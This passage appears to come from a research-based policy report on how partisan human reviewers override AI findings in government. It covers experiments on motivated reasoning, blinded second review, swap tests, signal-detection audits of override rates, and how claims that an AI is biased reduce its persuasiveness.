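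The Flemish officials made so few mistakes that there was little room for a bias to appear. They may simply have been better at reading tables than the Danish councillors, who gave wrong answers about a quarter of the time even when the suppliers were called A and B. Their preferences might have more influence on how they respond to an AI finding that calls for more judgment. Migchelbrink and colleagues also acknowledge that they may have had too few participants to detect some effects, and only 28% of the officials they invited completed the survey.

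In a second experiment, the researchers asked the same officials for advice on student housing and told them that politicians took little, some or strong interest in it. The level of interest made no clear difference to accuracy or bias. But a sentence in a survey about political interest puts much less pressure on an official than a minister who controls promotions does. In this respect, the justice department official who owes a job to a party is more like the councillors than the Flemish officials.

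Other research is less reassuring. Migchelbrink and colleagues cite a study by Lerusse and Van de Walle, who found local officials about as biased as local politicians when choosing between local and outside service providers. They also cite Petersen, Laumann and Jakobsen, who found motivated reasoning among high-school teachers interpreting information about performance. A civil service may also lean left or right overall. The Flemish officials rated themselves about 3 on average on a scale from 1 (left) to 7 (right). If most reviewers in a department share an outlook, they may all make the same mistake, and the overseer will take their agreement as a sign of accuracy.

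Unlike these experiments, the three studies in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) involved advice from an algorithm. Dutch participants played school board members who had to let one of three new teachers go. They saw a personnel officer's written assessment of each teacher and a score from 1 to 10 predicting how well she would perform. Some read that an algorithm had produced the scores, and others that consultants had. All read that the scores were 95% accurate. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written assessment, so participants had to decide which source to follow.

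In the first two studies, with 1,509 participants from the general public, most people ignored the scores. About 11% dismissed the teacher with the lowest score, whether an algorithm or consultants had produced it. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc had expected automation bias, but found no sign that people deferred more to a machine. The result also suggests that people readily override a score when doing so has no consequences for them, even after reading that it is highly accurate. The participants may have had good reason to do so, since the personnel officer's assessment was also evidence and nobody told them how reliable that assessment was.

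The second study also tested selective adherence, which means following advice only when it fits what one already believes. The teacher with the lowest score had a Moroccan surname for some participants and a typical Dutch one for others. Participants of Dutch descent dismissed the Moroccan-Dutch teacher 12.3% of the time and the Dutch one 8.6%, although the scores were identical. This is weak evidence, because a difference that large in either direction would arise by chance about 8% of the time if the surname had no effect. Most of the difference also came from people advised by consultants, who dismissed the Moroccan-Dutch teacher 12.9% of the time and the Dutch one 6.2%. Among those advised by the algorithm, the figures were 11.6% and 10.6%. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc could not establish that the source of the advice made a difference, but their results provide little evidence about selective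 adherence to algorithms in particular.

The third study, with 1,345 civil servants, did not reproduce the pattern. They followed the low score less often for the Moroccan-Dutch teacher than for the Dutch one, by 5.0% to 8.3%. They also followed advice from the algorithm less often than advice from the consultants, by 4.8% to 8.6%. They took part in February 2021, weeks after the Dutch government had resigned over the childcare benefits scandal, and many mentioned the scandal unprompted. Among those who had not known that public bodies used algorithms, the difference between following the algorithm and following the consultants was small enough to be due to chance.

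Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made civil servants alert to discrimination. The participants may also have wanted to look fair, since the survey panel had links to the government. Either way, they treated identical scores differently depending on the person's surname. That could be sensible, if they suspected the scores were biased against minorities, or it could be a new bias in the opposite direction.

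These studies concern ethnic stereotypes, so they can only suggest how reviewers would treat a finding that embarrasses their party. The scenario also had no correct answer, so the researchers could measure whether people were selective but not whether they were wrong. Reviewers' views of AI itself may also bias them. *Motivated reasoning about artificial intelligence in public policy* reports that, in two experiments on German citizens, attitudes towards AI caused motivated reasoning in all three policy areas tested. An overseer who picks reviewers for political balance could still end up with a panel of AI enthusiasts or AI sceptics.

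### Judges and the limits of training

The best evidence that a profession can protect people from this bias comes from the experiment on judges and ambiguous statutes described earlier. In *"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?*, Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues tested 253 American state judges and 800 members of the public. In one problem, a law forbade leaving debris in a wildlife preserve, and the defendants had left reusable water containers in the desert. Some participants read that the defendants were helping immigrants, and others read that they were construction workers.

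Among the public, 77% of hierarchical individualists thought the people helping immigrants had broken the law, but only 41% thought the construction workers had. Among egalitarian communitarians, the figures were 52% and 74%, respectively. Across this problem and another about abortion, members of the public were 22 percentage points more likely to find a violation when that verdict suited their values. The judges showed no such tendency, with an estimate slightly below zero and a margin of error of 12 points either way.

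That margin leaves room for a small bias. The judges' results were 20 times as likely if they had no bias as if they had a bias of 10 points, but only about 3 times as likely as if they had a bias of 5 points. Practising lawyers' estimated bias was also close to zero. Law students' was about 12 points, between the lawyers' and the public's, but the sample was too small to be sure that it differed from either the public's or zero.

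Kahan and colleagues' explanation for this is that professionals learn to recognise familiar kinds of problem. An experienced doctor sees a set of symptoms and quickly thinks of the few diseases worth testing for. Judges and lawyers likewise learn to notice what matters legally in a case, such as whether a container that someone means to reuse counts as debris, and to ignore who left it there. Students have only begun to learn this, which would explain their intermediate result.

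On this account, training protects judges only on the kinds of questions it covers, and being intelligent, careful or used to acting impartially is not enough to protect them on others. That would explain why the same judges split over climate change and marijuana. A judge who has interpreted hundreds of statutes has no comparable experience of estimating how a gun law affects crime.

Some questions that judges face every day may also fall outside their training. In 2011 Kentucky required judges to use risk scores when deciding whether to release defendants before trial. Stevenson, cited by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, found that judges tended to follow a low score when the defendant was white but override a similar score when the defendant was black. Releases rose at first, but the increase almost disappeared within a few years. The judges may have known other relevant facts about the defendants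 that the court records don't show. But skill at interpreting statutes doesn't guarantee skill at predicting what a defendant will do.

For the handgun finding, the closest equivalent to a judge reading a statute is probably a criminologist who evaluates crime policies. No result here shows that criminologists' training protects them in the same way. Many will have taken public positions on guns, and they may rarely learn whether an earlier judgment was wrong. An overseer should prefer specialists because they are more likely to spot real errors, but should still test whether they are also less biased.

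### Dividing the power to override

An overseer can bar politicians from overriding factual findings and still leave policy decisions to them. In the justice department, the party appointee could still recommend repealing the handgun ban, citing the freedom to carry a gun, but could not record that the system was wrong about crime. A career official or outside specialist trained in evaluating policies would decide whether it was wrong, and the appointee could ask that person for a fresh check.

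The evidence for this division is indirect. Danish councillors showed a large bias and Flemish officials did not, but they worked in different countries and read different tables. Studies that found officials as biased as politicians also count against the division. The stronger argument for it is that a specialist whom neither party can dismiss over a single finding has less to lose by accepting bad news. That protection is weaker if a minister chooses the specialist, so a body that neither party controls should make the appointment.

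Elected officials answer to voters and the specialist does not, which is a good reason for them to decide what to do about a finding, including doing nothing. Answering to voters doesn't make them better at judging whether the finding is true. Specialists can share an outlook too, so the department should choose specialists with different outlooks where it can, and give a disputed finding to two who disagree about the policy.

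### What a reviewer must write

An overseer should still require written reasons, because without them nobody can check an override. But the Danish results suggest that the overseer shouldn't expect this requirement to make a partisan reviewer fairer. The reviewer should therefore have to identify a particular fault that another person can test, such as wrong data, an unsuitable comparison, missing evidence or a conclusion that goes further than the figures, and show how correcting it would change the answer. An objection such as "The state changed its definition of assault in the second year, and without that change the fall disappears" would be enough if it were true, but "Local conditions differ" would not.

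Who reads the reviewer's reasons probably matters too. If politicians become more biased because they are preparing to defend themselves against opponents, it may help to have the reviewer write for a specialist who will check the reasons for accuracy and whose opinion the reviewer does not know. This is an inference from the researchers' explanation of the Danish results, since they tested only one imagined reader, who disagreed with the participant.

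Two experiments in other settings give it some support. American state legislators who received letters warning that false statements could damage their reputations and electoral chances were later less likely to receive a negative rating from fact-checkers. Discussion with peers reduced confirmation bias among policy experts at international organisations. In both cases people faced someone who might catch them in an error, which is different from having to win an argument.

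Publishing a reviewer's reasons would let outsiders check them, but the reviewer would again be writing for an audience of voters and party colleagues. The department could partly solve this by publishing the reasons after the specialist has ruled, though a reviewer who expects publication may still write to please the party. Keeping the reasons secret would be worse, because the public could not tell an honest correction from a partisan one.

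### Committing to a standard before seeing the result

The experienced councillors cited satisfaction figures when they liked them and other considerations when they did not. Similarly, in another experiment, left-leaning politicians generally ranked academic results below pupils' well-being, but reversed that order when they saw evidence that public schools had better academic results than private ones. Either ranking is defensible, but choosing one after seeing which supports a preferred conclusion is a problem.

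To prevent this, the department can keep the system's report sealed until the reviewer has agreed to the overseer's written standard of truth for the finding. For the handgun ban, the standard should also state how large a fall in crime, compared with similar states, counts as success. If the report meets the standard, the reviewer cannot reject it merely because another measure would have given a different answer.

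Reviewers also need a way to raise problems that nobody foresaw, because otherwise the agreed standard would protect the system's mistakes along with its correct findings. Suppose a reviewer learns that a large police force stopped reporting assaults halfway through the period studied. The reviewer should be able to object, but the file should show that the objection came after the result, and a second person should always examine it.

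The reviewer should commit to a test but not announce an expected answer. Earlier research suggests that people who have already committed to a view think about it in a less balanced way when they have to justify it. The case for sealing the answer is inferred from experiments in which politicians changed their criteria. Those experiments did not test whether committing in advance would stop them.

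### A second reviewer who does not know which side benefits

The Danish councillors' preferences stopped affecting their answers when "municipal" and "private" were replaced with A and B. The department can use similar blinding with a second reviewer. A clerk who has no part in the decision would prepare a version of the handgun report that describes only "a measure" and "an outcome", without saying whether the measure restricts guns or whether the outcome rose or fell.

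The second reviewer can then judge whether the comparison is fair, the arithmetic is right and the conclusion follows. The experiment used small tables, so it is an inference that the disguise would also work for a full report. A criminologist might still recognise the study from the number of states or the dates. The overseer can test the disguise by asking second reviewers to guess which side each report favours. If they guess right much more than half the time, the disguise is failing.

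Blinding removes the slant but not ordinary mistakes. The councillors still misread about a quarter of the tables labelled A and B. A blinded reviewer also doesn't know what the data is about, and so cannot spot problems such as a change in how one state records assaults. A specialist who sees the full report has to check objections of that kind.

The department also needs a rule for disagreements. Suppose that a first reviewer wrongly overrides 10% of correct findings that suit their side and 19% of correct findings that do not, which is the nine-point gap from the table experiments. The reviewer also overrides 60% of findings that really are wrong. A blinded second reviewer would agree to override 10% of correct findings, whichever side they suit, and 60% of wrong ones. With these invented figures, and assuming that reviewers make their mistakes independently, the share of findings that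 the department ends up overriding would be:

| | First reviewer alone | Second reviewer must agree | Third reviewer settles disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and congenial | 10% | 1% | 1.9% |
| Correct but uncongenial | 19% | 1.9% | 3.6% |
| Wrong | 60% | 36% | 50% |

If the second reviewer must agree, wrongful overrides become rare, but the department also keeps many more of the system's mistakes. In the last column, a third reviewer, as accurate as the second and also blinded, decides when the first two disagree. The first reviewer overrides 60% of wrong findings. The second agrees with 60% of those overrides, and the third rescues 60% of the remaining 40%, which makes 84% in all:

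60% × 84% = 50%

The department would then correct half of the system's mistakes while wrongly overriding fewer than one in twenty-five correct findings. Real reviewers will often be misled by the same flaw, so the actual benefit would be smaller. An overseer whose system is often wrong, or makes mistakes that do serious harm, should accept more wrongful overrides to catch more errors.

These steps make overriding a finding slower than accepting it, so a tired reviewer may start accepting everything. To counter this, the department can put its random sample of accepted findings through the same blinded review and ask the first reviewer to explain those decisions as well. Reviewers would then have less reason to agree with the system just to avoid work.

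Some findings can harm a person before a second reviewer has read them. An official who doubts an AI system's accusation of benefit fraud, for example, should be able to suspend the demand for repayment at once. The suspension should lapse after a fixed period, perhaps ten working days, unless the other reviewers uphold the objection. Without a deadline, a partisan reviewer could suspend an unwelcome finding indefinitely. The other reviewers should have to rule within that period, so that the accused person does not lose protection because of a backlog.

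## Testing whether reviewers reject findings for what they imply

An auditor can use an experiment and the department's records to test whether reviewers reject findings because of what they imply. In the experiment, called a swap test, similar groups of reviewers judge the same analysis, but each group sees the opposite conclusion from the other, so the auditor doesn't need to know which conclusion is true. Using the records requires an independent check of each finding, but the records show what reviewers do when their judgments affect real decisions.

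Both methods take more work than a checklist, but a department could pass a checklist with reviewers who reject every finding their party dislikes. The European Union's AI Act will require effective human oversight of high-risk systems, and *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares checklists with tests of how well that oversight works. A checklist could cover items such as whether reviewers have received training and have a stop button. In a test, researchers could watch reviewers at work and measure whether they catch the system's mistakes.

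### Running a swap test

The auditor writes two versions of a report on a handgun ban in an unnamed state. Both describe the same data, method and size of effect, but in one version violent crime fell by 8% compared with similar states, and in the other it rose by 8%. The auditor pairs reviewers who have the same party, training and experience, and gives each member of a pair a different version at random. Reviewers rate the quality of the analysis from 0 to 10, list its faults and say whether they would override it.

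Each reviewer should see only one version and should not have to state a political view just beforehand. Kahan reports the criticism that students in the original death-penalty experiment had recently given their opinions, so they may have denied that contrary evidence changed their views to avoid looking ill-informed. The auditor should also compare ratings of the evidence rather than changes of mind, because a reviewer with a firm prior can give a report its full weight and still barely change their view.

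The two versions must be equally clear to both camps. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) tested the clarity of AI replies they had written to everyday moral dilemmas. They asked 42 people to identify what each reply recommended and which value it appealed to. At least 85% of the answers had to be right, and accuracy could differ by no more than 5% between people who shared the reply's values and people who did not. An auditor could set the same standard for the two crime reports and check it with people who will not take part in the test itself.

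Suppose the test produces these average ratings, which are invented:

| | Report says the ban reduced crime | Report says the ban increased crime |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers who support the ban | 7.0 | 5.0 |
| Reviewers who oppose the ban | 6.0 | 6.5 |

Supporters rated their congenial version 2 points higher than the other, and opponents rated theirs half a point higher. The average, 1.25 points, is the auditor's estimate of how much reviewers favour congenial conclusions. The supporters' gap may be larger because both groups found it more believable that a ban would reduce crime, rather than because supporters are more biased.

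Differing prior beliefs about gun laws could also explain some of the 1.25 points. To separate their effect from that of party loyalty, the auditor can run a second test that keeps the conclusion fixed and changes only which party proposed the measure. If reviewers rate the same finding lower when it embarrasses their own party, those beliefs are a less likely explanation.

The test needs more people than many departments employ. If ratings typically vary by about 2 points between reviewers, the auditor needs about 63 ratings of congenial reports and 63 of uncongenial ones to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 1 point. Detecting a half-point difference takes four times as many ratings. A small department can join with others, or it can have each reviewer rate reports on several subjects, as long as nobody sees both versions of the same report.

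Replacing the reviewers with students or online volunteers would be easier but less informative. Kahan criticises a study that drew conclusions about climate sceptics from 41 New York University undergraduates, 30 of them women, because the sceptics most resistant to such findings tend to be conservative white men. Research on AI advice has a similar weakness. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies of how well people judge such advice, 20 of which used participants without relevant expertise.

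### Reviewers who guess that they are being tested

A reviewer who recognises a swap test can hide a bias by being unusually generous to the report whose implications they dislike. The department should tell reviewers when it hires them that some files will be tests, then mix those files, unmarked, into ordinary work. A clerk who keeps a list of the test files removes each one after a reviewer has judged it, so that no invented finding affects a real decision.

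After the test, the auditor can ask reviewers which files they thought were invented. If only those who failed to spot the invented files show bias, the others probably behaved more carefully because they knew they were being tested. If most reviewers spotted them, finding no bias is weak evidence that reviewers are unbiased, but a clear bias is still informative because they had reason to hide it.

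### Why the override rate misleads

Judges in New York City receive an assessment that recommends whether to release each defendant before trial. According to Davis Vanguard's *Judges in NYC Overrule Pretrial Release Recommendations, Study Finds* (2025), the assessment recommended unconditional release for nearly 80% of people charged with felonies between 2021 and 2023. Judges followed that recommendation about half the time in nonviolent cases and less than a third of the time in violent ones. These rates don't show whether judges disagreed more often in violent cases because they exaggerated the danger or because they knew things that the assessment left out.

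The same problem arises with partisan findings. In an invented example, an AI system issues 400 yes-or-no findings, 200 congenial to its reviewers and 200 uncongenial. An independent panel later checks each finding and establishes that the system was right on 180 in each set.

| | Congenial findings | Uncongenial findings |
|---|---|---|
| Correct findings overridden | 9 of 180 (5%) | 54 of 180 (30%) |
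| Wrong findings overridden | 8 of 20 (40%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| All findings overridden | 17 of 200 (8.5%) | 70 of 200 (35%) |
| Accuracy of the AI alone | 90% | 90% |
| Accuracy after review | 89.5% | 71% |

Because each question has only two answers, overriding a wrong finding produces a right one. Among the uncongenial findings, reviewers corrected 16 mistakes and introduced 54, leaving 142 of 200 right:

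180 − 54 + 16 = 142

An auditor who saw only the override rates, 8.5% and 35%, could not have told whether reviewers were rejecting findings for what they implied or catching an unreliable system's mistakes. The auditor also needs to know whether the accepted findings were correct. In this example, reviewers accepted 12 of the 20 incorrect findings that suited them and only 4 of the 20 that did not.

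### Separating skill from willingness to reject

The reviewers caught twice as many mistakes among the uncongenial findings. Signal detection theory can test whether they judged those findings more skilfully. It separates sensitivity, which is how well a person tells two kinds of thing apart, from the threshold, which is how much evidence the person demands before giving a particular answer. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose using it to study how well people detect an AI system's errors.

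The theory assumes that each finding arouses some suspicion in the reviewer. Wrong findings arouse more on average, but some correct findings arouse more suspicion than some wrong ones. The reviewer overrides any finding that arouses more suspicion than the reviewer's threshold. A reviewer with a low threshold catches more mistakes but also overrides more correct findings.

The auditor first converts each override rate into a z-score, the number of standard deviations above or below the middle of a bell curve at which that share of cases lies below. Writing H for the share of wrong findings that reviewers override and F for the share of correct ones, the formulas are:

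sensitivity = z(H) − z(F)

threshold = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

For the congenial findings, H is 40% and F is 5%:

sensitivity = −0.253 − (−1.645) = 1.39

threshold = −½ × (−0.253 − 1.645) = 0.95

For the uncongenial findings, H is 80% and F is 30%:

sensitivity = 0.842 − (−0.524) = 1.37

threshold = −½ × (0.842 − 0.524) = −0.16

The reviewers distinguished correct findings from incorrect ones about equally well in both sets. But they needed far less reason to reject a finding they disliked, with a gap of 1.11 between the two thresholds. More training in statistics might raise their sensitivity, but they would still reject findings they disliked too readily unless the training also changed their threshold for rejecting them.

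Experiments on political news have found the same pattern. Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?*, asked 274 Democrats and Republicans to judge 80 headlines as true or false. On average, their threshold for accepting a headline was 0.66 lower when the headline suited their party. *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias* also reports that whether a headline fitted people's politics affected their willingness to call it true but had no clear effect on their ability to tell true headlines from false ones. Perez Santangelo and Solovey (2023), in *Understanding belief in political statements using a model-driven experimental approach*, found that 1,353 people in Argentina more readily believed politicians' statements that fitted the participants' own politics, whether or not the statements were true.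 They note that such a bias could come from earlier knowledge as well as from loyalty.

Hubeny and colleagues also measured 15 personal traits, including open-mindedness and intellectual humility. No single trait was reliably linked to the partisan gap for both political headlines and claims about COVID-19 vaccines. An overseer therefore probably cannot use a personality questionnaire to find impartial reviewers, and has to test how they judge findings.

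### When a higher override rate is warranted

Suppose that the AI system is right on only 120 of the 200 uncongenial findings, and that everything else about the example stays the same. The reviewers still override 30% of correct uncongenial findings and 80% of wrong ones, which now means 36 correct findings and 64 wrong ones. Their override rate rises from 35% to 50%, but this time the overrides help:

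120 − 36 + 64 = 148

After review, 74% of the uncongenial answers are right, compared with 60% for the AI alone. The same habits that made the results much worse when the system was accurate now correct many of its mistakes.

Some of the increase would occur even if reviewers treated both sets identically. They override 5% of correct congenial findings and 40% of wrong ones. At the same rates, they would override 38 of the 200 uncongenial findings, or 19%, which is more than twice the congenial rate of 8.5%.

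It also makes sense to lower the threshold for a less reliable system. When wrongly overriding a finding is as costly as wrongly accepting one, the threshold that gives the most right answers is:

best threshold = ln(correct findings ÷ wrong findings) ÷ sensitivity

Here ln is the natural logarithm. With a sensitivity of 1.37, the best threshold is about 1.6 if the system is right nine times in ten, and about 0.3 if it is right six times in ten. The system's lower accuracy on uncongenial findings would warrant a gap of 1.3, which is more than the reviewers' actual gap of 1.11. Their thresholds are too low in both sets, but the auditor cannot accuse them of treating uncongenial findings more harshly than the system's record justifies.

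This defence works only if reviewers had evidence, such as the calibration records described earlier, that the system was less accurate on that side. If they lowered their threshold because they disliked the findings, they were right by luck and may do harm when the system improves.

The department can avoid much of this uncertainty by assigning findings at random to reviewers from both parties. A finding that is uncongenial to one reviewer is congenial to another, so random assignment would make the congenial and uncongenial sets about equally difficult, and the system about equally accurate on both. It would then be hard to attribute a large threshold gap to the quality of the findings.

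### Measuring appropriate reliance

Research on AI advice uses the term "appropriate reliance" for following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Raees and Papangelis found no agreed way to measure it. Some common measures, such as how often people agree with the AI or switch to its answer, don't account for whether the AI was right. A reviewer who already had the right answer may also appear to rely appropriately on a correct AI, even though the advice made no difference.

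Twenty of the 22 reviewed studies recorded a person's answer both before and after the advice, and ten used measures that avoid these problems by comparing both answers with the correct one. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which a person who was wrong at first switches to the AI's correct answer. Relative self-reliance is the share in which a person who was right at first resists the AI's wrong answer. An auditor can calculate both separately for congenial and uncongenial advice. A partisan reviewer would show low relative AI reliance when correct advice is uncongenial, and low relative self-reliance when wrong advice is congenial.

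When the AI predicts a number, such as next year's assaults, the auditor can measure how far reviewers move towards it. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) calls this the weight of advice. A reviewer who first predicts 100 extra assaults, sees the AI's prediction of 400 and settles on 250 has moved halfway, which is a weight of 0.5. If reviewers give similar predictions a weight of 0.7 when they are congenial and 0.2 when they are not, the auditor should investigate.

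*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates the harm of following the AI too often or too rarely from the harm of following it in the wrong cases. It compares reviewers with an ideal decision-maker who makes the best use of the case details, the AI's answer and the reviewer's own first answer. It then calculates how well the ideal decision-maker would do if forced to follow the AI exactly as often as the reviewers did. In another invented example, the ideal decision-maker is right 94% of the time, the same decision-maker under that constraint 86% and the reviewers 82%. Of the reviewers' 12-point shortfall, 8 points come from following the AI too often or too rarely and 4 from following it in the wrong cases.

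These measures require reviewers to state an answer before they see the AI's, which may make them defend their own. The department could therefore collect first answers only in test files and keep them private.

### An audit of bail judges

The most thorough available audit of real overrides is *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023). It covers judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city who decide whether to release defendants before trial. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again, and recommended release or detention. By law, the judges could consider only those risks.

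The researchers first had to separate judges who were stricter than the algorithm from judges who predicted worse. A judge who releases 70% of defendants when the algorithm would release 80% must override it often, even if she agrees about who is most dangerous. So they compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. For this judge, they would estimate how many defendants would have missed court or been arrested again if the court had released the 70% with the lowest risk scores. If more of the defendants she released missed court or were arrested again, her overrides made the decisions less accurate.

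A harder problem was that nobody can know what a detained defendant would have done if released. Depending on whether the researchers assumed the best or the worst about every detained defendant, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%. They got a far more precise answer because the city assigned cases to judges almost at random. Different judges therefore saw similar defendants, and lenient judges released many whom strict ones would have detained. The researchers used the outcomes of those releases to estimate what the detained defendants would have done.

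The study found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that nearly 70% did no better than chance at choosing which cases to override. On average, overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. But the other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm, and a rule that discouraged all overrides would have lost the benefit of their judgment. An overseer should therefore look at individual reviewers as well as the average.

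The successful judges were similar to the others in political affiliation and experience, though fewer had worked in law enforcement. The less successful ones were more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had committed a serious violent offence while awaiting trial. The audit's results show that overrides can be bad for reasons that have little to do with party, but it did not test whether judges reject findings that conflict with their politics.

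Other agencies will have missing outcomes too. If a reviewer overrides an accusation of benefit fraud and nobody investigates further, the department never learns whether the accusation was true. The department could send a random sample of cases for full investigation, whatever the reviewer decided, but it should suspend any penalty until each investigation ends.

### Small numbers and disputed answers

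The 400 findings in the worked example are enough to establish the threshold gap, which is 1.11 with a margin of error of about 0.46 if the findings are independent. The evidence that reviewers were equally skilled with both sets is much weaker, because each set has only 20 wrong findings. The true difference in sensitivity could be as large as 0.9 in either direction. The auditor should also check whether a few reviewers made most of the wrongful overrides, since one partisan reviewer can make a whole department look biased.

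When there are few wrong findings, reviewers may override all or none of them, and a rate of 0% or 100% has no z-score. Hubeny and colleagues replace 0% with 1 ÷ (2 × the number of items). If reviewers overrode none of 20 wrong findings, the auditor would use 1 ÷ 40, or 2.5%. The auditor could then calculate a z-score, but would still have little evidence.

Reviewers accused of bias may reply that the panel was wrong about which findings were correct. The auditor can calculate how many of the panel's rulings would have to change to alter the result. If 19 of the 54 overrides of uncongenial findings that the panel counted as wrong were actually right, the reviewers would have corrected 35 mistakes and introduced 35, so their overrides would have done no harm overall. They would still have overridden 22% of correct uncongenial findings, compared with 5% of correct congenial ones. Those rates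 would be equal only if about 47 of the 54 overrides were right. The panel should not know which findings reviewers overrode, because that could influence its rulings.

Some disputes have no agreed answer. Langer, Baum and Schlicker point out that no one can say which unfair outputs reviewers missed until someone chooses a standard of fairness. In such cases, the auditor can use methods that do not require a correct answer. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a field experiment in college admissions, tests only whether different scores lead to different decisions about the same applicant. Likewise, the swap test can show that reviewers judge identical evidence by its conclusion, even though it cannot show which conclusion is true.

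Other findings are too rare for an auditor to learn much from reviewers' records. A reviewer who wrongly overrides none of ten correct findings could still have a true rate of wrongful overrides as high as 26%. The auditor can combine records on similar subjects or plant more test cases. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) proposes planted tests mainly to find people who trust AI too much, but notes that they could also identify people who trust it too little. For a finding that may arise only once, such as the safety of a particular nuclear waste store, a blinded second review is more useful than a statistical test.

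### What result would clear the reviewers

Before the test, the auditor should set the largest difference that can be ignored. Reviewers pass only if the whole margin of error falls within that limit. Finding no difference is not enough, because a test with ten reviewers would miss most biases. Suppose the department will tolerate a gap of 5 percentage points between the rates at which reviewers wrongly override congenial and uncongenial findings. If they wrongly override 9 of 180 correct findings in each set, the gap is zero with a margin of error of about 4.5 points, and they pass. With 50 correct findings in each set and the same 5% rate, the margin is about 8.5 points, and the result is inconclusive.

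Before clearing the reviewers, the auditor should also check that their ratings in the swap test differ by no more than a small, agreed amount, and that in recorded cases they catch mistakes in congenial findings about as often as in uncongenial ones. A larger difference in how often they catch mistakes need not count against them if the system's lower accuracy on uncongenial findings justifies it and they had evidence of that lower accuracy at the time. If reviewers pass the swap test but show an unexplained difference in real cases, they may have recognised the test, or the real findings may differ in ways the auditor has missed. The department should then assign findings at random and repeat the analysis before accusing anyone.

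Passing the test clears the reviewers of bias only as a group and only on the subjects tested. Reviewers who are impartial about gun laws may not be impartial about vaccines, and an average can conceal one very partisan reviewer. Reviewers can also be unbiased but bad at their job, since overriding findings at random treats both parties equally. Even when there is no sign of bias, the auditor should report whether findings are more accurate after review than before.

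## Presenting an unwelcome finding to a public that has been told the AI is biased

When people hear that an AI system favours the other party, the system persuades them less, even when it is right, but it keeps most of its influence. Suppose reviewers at the justice department have checked and upheld the system's finding that the handgun ban reduced violent crime. The day before publication, the governor says on television that people who hate gun owners built the system. The department cannot undo the remark and can only choose how to present the finding. Researchers have tested several ways of presenting unwelcome evidence, mostly in experiments on climate change and vaccines that did not involve AI.

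### What a charge of bias does

In the experiment by DiGiuseppe and Robison, ChatGPT was told to stay truthful and had three turns to argue against each participant's economic misconception, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Among participants who had read no warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4.

Other participants first read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed, and their agreement fell by 0.93 points. A further group also read about the political donations and remarks of Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and saw a photograph of him with a politician from that party. Their agreement fell by 0.86 points, which is the 28% loss in persuasion reported earlier. Without a warning, 34% of people gave up the belief entirely, compared with 22% of those given the stronger warning.

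The messages about Altman were all true. Democrats saw him with President Trump, and Republicans saw him with Nancy Pelosi, the former Democratic Speaker of the House. A critic can therefore use true information to make the same company look hostile to either party.

People who read the stronger warning wrote more to ChatGPT and argued with it more, but they did not become clearly more dismissive. The warning had a similar effect on Democrats and Republicans, and DiGiuseppe and Robison found no sign that it affected only strong partisans.

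People who hear that a source is biased have reason to discount it only when it argues in the direction of the bias. A Republican who believes in rent control should, if anything, find ChatGPT's case against it more convincing after reading that ChatGPT leans left. Yet the warnings reduced persuasion even after DiGiuseppe and Robison controlled for whether the mistaken belief matched the participant's party. That looks more like hostility to the source than a reasoned discount. But no group read that ChatGPT favoured its own side, so we cannot tell from the experiment how much of the reduction came from party loyalty.

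### Who welcomes an AI adviser

People's trust in an AI adviser also depends on what they expect it to change. *Algorithm Aversion is Motivated* (Cornil, Claudy and Calderon Urbina, 2025) reports that liberals were more willing to let AI advise on a policy, and thought it more impartial, when the existing policy leaned conservative, while conservatives were more willing when it leaned liberal. Both groups apparently welcomed AI because it might change a policy they disliked. The pattern did not extend to other kinds of adviser.

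On this account, opponents of the handgun ban would at first welcome an AI review of it, and supporters would be wary. A poll taken before the review would poorly predict who will trust the system after it endorses the ban. The department could use the opponents' early goodwill by asking them to comment on the method before anyone knows the result.

Publishing the system's test results may not win over people who dislike AI. In the German experiments reported in *Motivated reasoning about artificial intelligence in public policy*, 1,692 people saw how many applicants for parking permits were satisfied with the service they received. When the table compared two unnamed municipalities, participants' attitudes to AI did not affect their answers. Others saw the same figures labelled as a comparison between human clerks and an AI system. Compared with people who saw the neutral labels, those whose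 attitudes best fitted the correct answer were about 20 percentage points more likely to find it, while those whose attitudes most conflicted with it were over 20 points less likely.

A second experiment, with 2,464 people, produced a similar pattern for the safety of self-driving cars. When the figures were about predictions of whether prisoners would reoffend, people interpreted them less accurately if they conflicted with their views, but not clearly more accurately if they agreed with them. The department should state its system's accuracy in words and percentages, because a table of raw counts makes it easier for readers to find the answer they expect.

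### Whether general warnings weaken accurate AI too

Warnings about AI can protect people from manipulation. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) had 3,208 Americans talk with AI systems instructed to shift their political views. Some participants first read that such systems can be prompted to persuade or manipulate and may present information selectively. These warnings cut the change in people's views by 48%, though the pooled reduction was only about 2 points on a 100-point scale. Disclosing which way the AI would argue made no clear difference, and general trust in AI did not fall significantly.

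If the same warning halved the influence of an accurate system, it would also protect people's misconceptions. Orchinik and Rand leave that question to later research, but two other experiments are fairly reassuring. DiGiuseppe and Robison told one group that AI systems may be biased despite their designers' efforts, without naming a party. This group changed their minds about as much as people who read no notice (a difference of 0.03 points). In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) told some participants that an AI would try to talk them out of a conspiracy theory, and the warning did not detectably weaken the AI's effect.

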